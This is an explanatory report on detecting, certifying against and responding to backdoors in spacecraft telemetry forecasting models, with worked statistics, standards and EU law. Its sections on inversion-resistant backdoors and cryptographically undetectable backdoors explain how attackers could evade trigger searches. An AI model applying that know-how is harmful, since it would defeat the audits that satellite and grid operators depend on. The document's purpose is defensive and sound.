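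An auditor who receives only the finished model cannot use this defence, because it needs the training data. A satellite operator could use it during each monthly update, but it might not work against backdoors like ESA's. ESA's organisers inserted identical copies of the trigger at regular intervals, so the earlier copy is as easy to predict from the later one as the later is from the earlier, and the backward model has nothing to detect. The second filter may also work poorly, because clean windows of periodic telemetry resemble each other too. *TimeGuard* acknowledges a similar limit for triggers and targets that imitate common patterns, since removing the matching windows discards normal data and keeping them may preserve the backdoor.

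### Backdoors that resist inversion

An attacker can also design a backdoor to defeat the search. Hwang and Seok describe two such methods for classifiers. GRASP shrinks the region around the trigger where the backdoor responds, so gradient-based searches are less likely to find the trigger. BELT trains the model so that inexact versions of the trigger do not set off the backdoor.

The same idea could work on a forecaster. An attacker could add distorted triggers to the training data and follow each one with normal telemetry, which would teach the model to copy only the exact pattern. Searches like Marzetta's depend on the model also responding to patterns close to the trigger. Suppose a starting guess has to be close to the trigger in five properties, such as height, width, timing, period and slope. If the attacker halves the tolerance for each, the search needs 2⁵, or 32, times as many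 evenly spaced guesses.

This precision makes the attack less reliable. Noise, missing readings or averaging could alter the trigger before it reaches the model, and a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger would then fail to activate. This is less of a problem for an attacker who can edit files on a server than for one who has to spoof a spacecraft's signals.

### Undetectable backdoors

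Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical search. The main result is in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A procedure is not efficient if its running time grows exponentially with the length of the attacker's secret key. The result has two versions, which differ in what the auditor can see.

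In the first version, the auditor can submit inputs and read the outputs but cannot look inside the model. The attacker adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. If it does, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so finding an input that sets off the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. The construction works for any classifier if the signature scheme is secure.

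The idea should also work on forecasters. An ESA context has 1,200 values, and a common type of signature has 512 bits, so the attacker could hide one bit in the last digit of each of 512 values. But an auditor with the weights and the code could notice the signature checker, which is not part of a standard N-HiTS model.

The second version holds even if the auditor has the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower group of models, whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The proof covers models built on random Fourier features, which turn the input into randomly chosen waves, and networks with one hidden layer of random weights.

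Neither proof applies to a forecaster fine-tuned on poisoned telemetry. ESA's attacker changes only the data, and therefore cannot add a signature checker or choose the random numbers. Fine-tuning also changes every weight in a network with many layers, and the auditor may have the clean predecessor for comparison. A dishonest contractor who supplies a complete model has more freedom. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended the second kind of guarantee to neural networks that the seller has obfuscated, or scrambled so that nobody can work out how they function. An operator can guard against this by refusing obfuscated models and requiring a standard architecture.

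### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for certain problems, a backdoor can be removed even if nobody can detect it. Some of their results concern functions that are close to linear or polynomial and take real-valued inputs, so they are more relevant to forecasting than theory about class labels is.

In the linear case, suppose the correct forecast is 0.2 times the older reading plus 0.8 times the newer one, so readings of 20 and 22 should give 21.6. A backdoored model forecasts 25 for exactly these readings and is correct otherwise. The operator, who doesn't know this, picks a random shift, such as 3 and −5, and asks the model for two other forecasts. The shifted readings, 23 and 17, give 18.2, and the shift alone gives −3.4. Subtracting the second from the first gives 21.6, the correct forecast.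 The operator repeats this with many shifts and combines the answers in a way that tolerates a few bad ones.

The method needs two things. The true relationship must be close to linear or polynomial, and the model must be accurate on most of the randomly shifted inputs. Spacecraft telemetry may not satisfy either. There is a further problem with ESA's backdoors, which respond to a trigger added to almost any normal context. If the shift $r$ is another stretch of telemetry, the shifted context still contains the trigger:

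$$f_p(X+T+r)-f_p(r)\approx f_c(X+r)+T-f_c(r).$$

For a linear forecaster, the right-hand side equals $f_c(X)+T$, so the false copy survives. Random noise strong enough to mask the trigger might work better, but the forecaster was not trained on such inputs and could forecast them badly.

Fine-tuning on clean data also requires no knowledge of the trigger, but its results on forecasters vary widely. *TimeGuard* fine-tuned poisoned models on trusted data equal to 5 percent of the training windows. Against BackTime, this raised the attack error from 15.9 to 51.1 on the weather data but only from 14.2 to 18.2 on the traffic data, where the triggered forecasts stayed close to the attacker's target. Xiang and colleagues found that only fine-tuning on half of the training data almost entirely removed the backdoor planted by their own attack. An operator with that much trusted data and the clean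 predecessor could discard the suspect model and fine-tune a new copy of the predecessor.

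## From a reconstructed trigger to a certification decision

After a search finds a pattern that causes a strong response, the operator must decide whether to put the model into service. Kotowski and colleagues modelled their competition on this stage, when a newly fine-tuned forecaster goes through verification and certification. They warn that data drift, a new mission phase or a new command sequence can look like poisoning, so they want spacecraft experts to judge what the pattern is.

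### Same weights, different histories

A thought experiment shows why experts have to be involved. Two operators fly identical satellites and start from the same clean forecaster. The first satellite fires its thrusters in pairs of burns 400 time steps apart, and each burn leaves a bump in channel 44. The second satellite makes no burns, but an intruder edits its telemetry file to match the first satellite's exactly. Both operators then fine-tune with the same code, random seeds and hardware, so they get identical weights, and both models forecast a second bump 400 steps after the first.

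The forecast is right for the first satellite and false for the second. The auditor cannot find out which satellite the model belongs to by testing it, because every test, including any invented later, starts from the same weights and gives the same result. The training data would not help either, since the two files are identical. The two cases differ in what the satellites did and who edited the file.

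The pattern can still make one explanation more likely. Equipment that switches on and off could produce a square wave, but it is hard to think of a manoeuvre that would produce the irregular switching of trigger 19. Suppose attacks account for 1 in 100 unexplained responses, and an attack is 50 times as likely as the equipment to produce a pattern like this one. The odds of an attack then rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34 percent. But estimating the factor of 50 requires knowledge of the spacecraft, and an outside auditor who doesn't know what channel 44 measures has no basis for it.

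Records kept outside the training data can be more decisive. A real burn should appear in the command log and in channels that the model never uses, such as fuel pressure. It also changes the orbit, which ground stations can measure without relying on the satellite's telemetry. An intruder who edits three channels would have to make them agree with all of these records. The checks are weaker for slow drift, because no command marks when a sensor starts to age.

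Weber and Franke list biased mission data and poisoned mission data as separate risks that both produce an erroneous model. They trace bias to honest shortcuts in data collection, technical failures and compromised insiders. So a colleague's innocent explanation for a pattern is still worth checking against a record that the colleague could not have changed.

### Whether the origin should matter

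An operator might reply that none of this is necessary. If a false forecast could push a spacecraft into safe mode and waste fuel, the model should fail certification, whoever or whatever caused the response.

This seems right as far as the model is concerned, because an innocent origin does not make a dangerous false forecast acceptable. The experts also have an easier question to answer under this reply, which is what the spacecraft actually does after the pattern appears. In the thought experiment, a second burn follows the pattern on one satellite and nothing follows it on the other, so only one of the two identical models should pass.

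Whether the trigger is accidental or planted still affects the size of the risk. If the pattern occurs naturally once every two years, an accidental flaw would cause about one false forecast in that time, at a random moment. An attacker could send the pattern on any day, including the day of a critical manoeuvre.

Whether the trigger was planted or learned from a faulty sensor also affects what else the operator has to check. A planted trigger means somebody had access to the telemetry or the servers, so every model trained on data from the same source becomes suspect. If the model learned its response from a faulty sensor, the operator has to correct the sensor data, or the model will learn it again at the next update.

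The harder problem for the reply is setting a threshold for harm. Every forecasting model makes some errors, and some of those errors will follow a recognisable pattern, so a rule that failed every model with a harmful response would reject some models that nobody had tampered with.

### Natural trojans

TrojAI's researchers studied such accidental weaknesses in other kinds of model. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans", because "trojan" implies intent. They imagine a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility and learns to associate football pitches with schools, because schools often have them and military bases rarely do. An army that knew this could build a pitch on its base to make the model classify the base as a school.

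To find out whether accidental weaknesses cause false alarms, Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had flagged as poisoned. Their counts for the first twelve rounds total 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7 percent. The share ranged from 1 percent in one round to 14 percent in two others.

These models tended to have had more adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately disturbed inputs so that it learns to resist them. In a round on judging the sentiment of reviews, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 collections used in the round. Neither feature explained every case, and many other clean models with the same settings caused no false alarms. Reese and colleagues did not establish that the misjudged models contained real weaknesses.

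They tested for real weaknesses more directly with traffic-sign classifiers, computing the most misleading patch they could for each clean and each poisoned model. A large patch, 48 pixels wide in the corner of a 256-pixel image, consistently misled both kinds of model. They also tried small patches on the sign itself, about the size of the planted triggers. Apart from those that had recovered a planted trigger, these worked on at most 80 percent of images, whereas the planted triggers worked on nearly all.

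The search also recovered planted triggers without targeting them. Reese and colleagues took the small patches that worked on more than 80 percent of images in poisoned models and selected those aimed at a class of sign that had a planted trigger. Of these, 73 percent led to the same false label as the trigger.

A strong response is therefore better evidence of tampering than the fact that the model responds at all. But TrojAI designed its triggers to work almost every time, and an attacker could choose one that works on only 70 percent of images and looks accidental. Nobody has made the same comparison for forecasters.

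A third experiment shows how hard it can be to explain an accidental weakness. Reese and colleagues trained a classifier on over a million satellite images of about 60 kinds of place. Its error rate on military facilities differed greatly between images taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and those taken at other times. It also differed sharply between map zones from 30 to 60 degrees east and other zones.

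Reese and colleagues treat time and place as independent, but both may reflect the same weakness. If the times are in universal time, a satellite that always passes over in the late morning would photograph those longitudes at about that hour. An engineer who considered only the time could blame the light when the region was the cause. The same problem arises with forecasting models, where a response that seems to depend on one channel may come from an event that affects several.

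### A guarantee and a failed search

If the search finds nothing, the auditor has to say how much that proves. The strongest possible result would be a mathematical guarantee covering every trigger of a given size. For the toy forecaster with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, this is easy. If an attacker can change each reading by at most 0.05 degrees, the forecast can change by at most

$$0.2\times 0.05 + 0.8\times 0.05 = 0.05 \text{ degrees},$$

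whatever the trigger looks like.

The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) describes ways to attempt such proofs for neural networks. Some of these methods calculate limits that the output cannot exceed for any input in a given range. The handbook comes from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes common standards for ESA, national agencies and industry.

The limits tend to become loose as they pass through a network. Suppose two neurons always output the same number, between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks each neuron separately doesn't account for the outputs being equal, so it gives a range from −1 to 1. ECSS reports that verification becomes difficult even for shallow networks and can take more computing power than training. It advises engineers to use these methods with care and confirm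 the results by sampling.

To certify a forecaster, a proof would have to rule out a particular kind of false response, such as a copy of the trigger, while still allowing correct responses to real changes. A forecaster that hardly responds to anything would be useless.

A failed search supports a much weaker statement, because another starting guess or a different loss might have succeeded. The strongest claim an auditor could make would look something like this, with invented numbers:

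> Using settings fixed in advance, the method found no additive trigger in this model file that lasts 75 steps, has a height between 0.03 and 0.2, and makes the forecast copy it after 400 steps. In tests on 50 other models with planted triggers of this kind, it found 40. It raised 3 false alarms on 59 clean models.

This claim doesn't cover triggers that replace readings or produce a different shape. The detection rate is also uncertain. With 40 successes in 50 trials, the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence limit is about 68 percent. The auditor would have to make the test models the way an attacker might have made the suspect one. The auditor would also need to state a hash of the suspect model's file, because the claim no longer applies if the weights change.

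The competition does not give a detection rate for such a claim, because its score has no cut-off for counting a trigger as found. Someone could estimate a rate by running the public code on the 44 poisoned models and counting the reconstructions that set off the backdoor. But that rate would probably be too high, because the competitors developed their methods on those same models. Testing on new models would give a fairer estimate.

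### What passing the test means

Even with a known detection rate, the chance that a passing model contains a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose 2 percent of models are poisoned, the method detects 80 percent of those, and it wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models. Of 10,000 models, 200 are poisoned and 9,800 are clean. The method flags 160 poisoned models and 490 clean ones, and it passes 40 poisoned models and 9,310 clean ones. This gives

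$$P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{40}{9{,}350}\approx 0.4\%, \qquad P(\text{poisoned}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{160}{650}\approx 25\%.$$

Passing therefore cuts the risk of a backdoor from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. Three out of four flagged models are clean, so rejecting every flagged model without further investigation would discard many clean ones.

The 2 percent is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. The table shows how much the choice of figure matters when the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

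| Models poisoned beforehand | Chance that a passing model is poisoned | Chance that a flagged model is poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 20% | 5% | 80% |

An operator with no sign of an intrusion might think the first row is closest to their situation. After a confirmed break-in at the contractor that trained the model, the last row might be more realistic, and the same passing result would then leave a 1 in 20 chance of a backdoor.

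The calculation also assumes that attackers use triggers the method was built to find. Suppose half of them use other kinds, and the method flags the resulting models no more often than clean ones. It then misses 115 of the 200 poisoned models, and the chance that a passing model is poisoned triples to 1.2 percent. If all attackers use other kinds, a passing model is as likely to be poisoned as an untested one, at 2 percent.

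A second test could reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would flag 128 of the 160 poisoned models again but only about 25 of the 490 clean ones. A model flagged twice would then have an 84 percent chance of being poisoned. But TrojAI's detectors often misjudged the same clean models. In the worst case, the second test would flag all 490 again, and that chance would be 21 percent, slightly lower than after one test. The command log is a better second check because it doesn't depend on the model.

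### What standards and law require

Kotowski and colleagues write that any software used in space operations must be thoroughly verified and qualified under ECSS guidelines, and they want that process to include checks for backdoors soon.

The ECSS handbook currently contains guidelines for machine learning but no requirements. It says existing software quality rules suit deterministic control programs but not systems that learn. When the handbook appeared in November 2024, space agencies, including ESA, had no finished standard for qualifying AI, and each project had to set its own. The guidelines do not cover the most critical class of software, on which lives may depend.

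The handbook lists poisoning as one type of attack on a model. Its section on adversarial testing recommends feeding the model deceptive inputs and checking the predictions, and leaves each project team to judge which attacks are feasible. It doesn't mention searching for an unknown trigger, so a team could follow this advice carefully and never test the pattern that activates a backdoor.

The handbook's advice on data and transfer learning would help an auditor more. ECSS advises projects to know where their data came from, protect it from corruption in storage and keep every version used in training, so that others can reproduce the process. It also suggests avoiding transfer learning, which adapts an existing model to a new task, because the new model may inherit unwanted behaviour from the old one. This is hard to reconcile with monthly fine-tuning, where each new model starts from the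 previous model's weights.

According to Kotowski and colleagues, ESA's *Catalogue of Security Risks for AI Applications in Space* lists data poisoning and trojan horse attacks among the nine most common AI security threats. It also gives examples and possible mitigations. Most outsiders cannot read the full catalogue, but Kotowski and colleagues have published a graphical summary.

A separate ESA project has developed a framework for verifying machine learning in space, with anomaly detection in satellite telemetry as one of its three test cases. The project aims to extend the handbook and prepare for an industry-wide standard.

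Guidance from outside ESA also covers this threat. SPARTA is a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and countermeasures, run by the Aerospace Corporation in the United States. Its *Machine Learning Data Integrity* describes how an attacker can plant a trigger through training data, where a few poisoned examples among thousands or millions could easily go unnoticed. In Europe, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), from the telecommunications standards body ETSI, treats backdoors separately from other poisoning. ETSI's technical reports are non-binding guidance.

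The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to search for triggers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pretrained components. The article does not mention trigger searches, but a regulator could decide that a search is an appropriate measure.

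The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so a grid forecaster could fall under Article 15. The list does not name spacecraft operations. The original timetable applied these duties to the listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively.

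The ECSS space guidelines take several definitions from the EU's aviation safety agency. The guidelines also describe a joint group of two aviation standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, with more than 500 members. The group published a list of concerns about AI in aircraft, then began work on a certification standard. The guidelines' summary of that work covers development, verification and validation, but doesn't mention poisoning.

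### Repeating the check

A certificate no longer covers a model after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes the weights and can introduce a new backdoor. ECSS similarly suggests evaluating and testing a model again after engineers compress it to fit on a spacecraft's computer.

The AI Act is less strict about updates. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a learning system if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. Monthly fine-tuning could qualify.

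Searching one model a month takes little compute, but searching all of a satellite's models can take days. Suppose a satellite has 3,000 channels and the operator trains a separate forecaster for every three. Searching all 1,000 models each month would take about 12 days on one machine with Marzetta's method, or about 23 hours with the method from the runners-up.

The false alarms would cost more than the computing. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the operator would have to investigate 50 clean models every month. If each investigation took one working day, the work would keep more than two engineers busy full time.

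Engineers could save time by listing the responses they have already explained, such as the second burn of a pair, and ignoring them in next month's audit. They would need to protect this list, because an attacker who saw it would know which responses the auditor ignores. They should also remove an entry when the satellite stops the behavior that explains it.

Comparing each model only with the previous month's can miss a backdoor that grows slowly. Suppose the auditor ignores any new response smaller than 0.01. An attacker could strengthen a backdoor by 0.009 every month without crossing that threshold and reach 0.054 after six months, about the height of many competition triggers. The auditor can prevent this by also comparing each new model with an older one that has passed a full check. Harmless differences from the older model will accumulate too, so the auditor will occasionally need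 to replace it with a newer model that has passed a full check.

A model that keeps learning in orbit would have no fixed version to certify. ECSS considers such learning unlikely in the near future and puts it outside the scope of its handbook. It does suggest checking the health of the data on board, or regularly sending samples of the training data to the ground for review.

### Options after a finding

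Once a search finds a harmful response, the operator can reject the model, go back to an earlier version, try a repair, or use the model under closer supervision.

Rejecting a model is easiest when the previous one is still accurate enough to use. But the operator should first test the pattern on that previous model, because the tampering may have happened earlier. If the operator has kept all monthly versions, testing them takes only a few forecasts each. Suppose the versions up to March do not respond to the pattern and those from April onwards do. The operator can then go back to the March model and look for the cause in the data and access records for the April update. The April model may have learned the pattern from a real manoeuvre, in which case the same records should show that manoeuvre.

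Going back to an earlier model discards what the model learned in later updates. The operator can recover some of this by fine-tuning the March model on later data, if a trustworthy copy of that data exists.

A repair keeps the update but is harder to certify, since it may leave part of the backdoor in place. The right repair may also depend on whether the response was planted or arose naturally. Reese and colleagues explain that further training can sometimes make a language model unlearn a planted trigger, whereas a natural one may require better training data. Unlearning could harm a forecaster if its response was correct, because it would teach the model to ignore a real manoeuvre.

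After a repair, the auditor has to run the full search again, because other triggers may still work even if the reconstructed one no longer does. This search should preferably use a second method that the engineers did not use to guide the repair.

Supervision may be the only choice when the operator needs the forecast and has no trustworthy alternative. ECSS recommends a "safety cage", a set of conventional checks around the model that can limit what it does. The cage could block a forecast that exceeds physical limits or differs too much from the March model's. It would not catch a false forecast that stays within normal limits, which attacks like GridTroj are designed to produce.

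How much supervision the operator needs depends on what a false forecast could cause. ECSS ranks software from A to D by the consequences of failure. Software that could cause the loss of a mission is in category B without other protection, and in category C if hardware, other software or an operating procedure provides adequate protection. Requiring an engineer to approve any action based on the forecast could count as such a procedure, but it would help only if the engineer could compare the forecast with something else, such as the raw telemetry and the March model's forecast for the same period.
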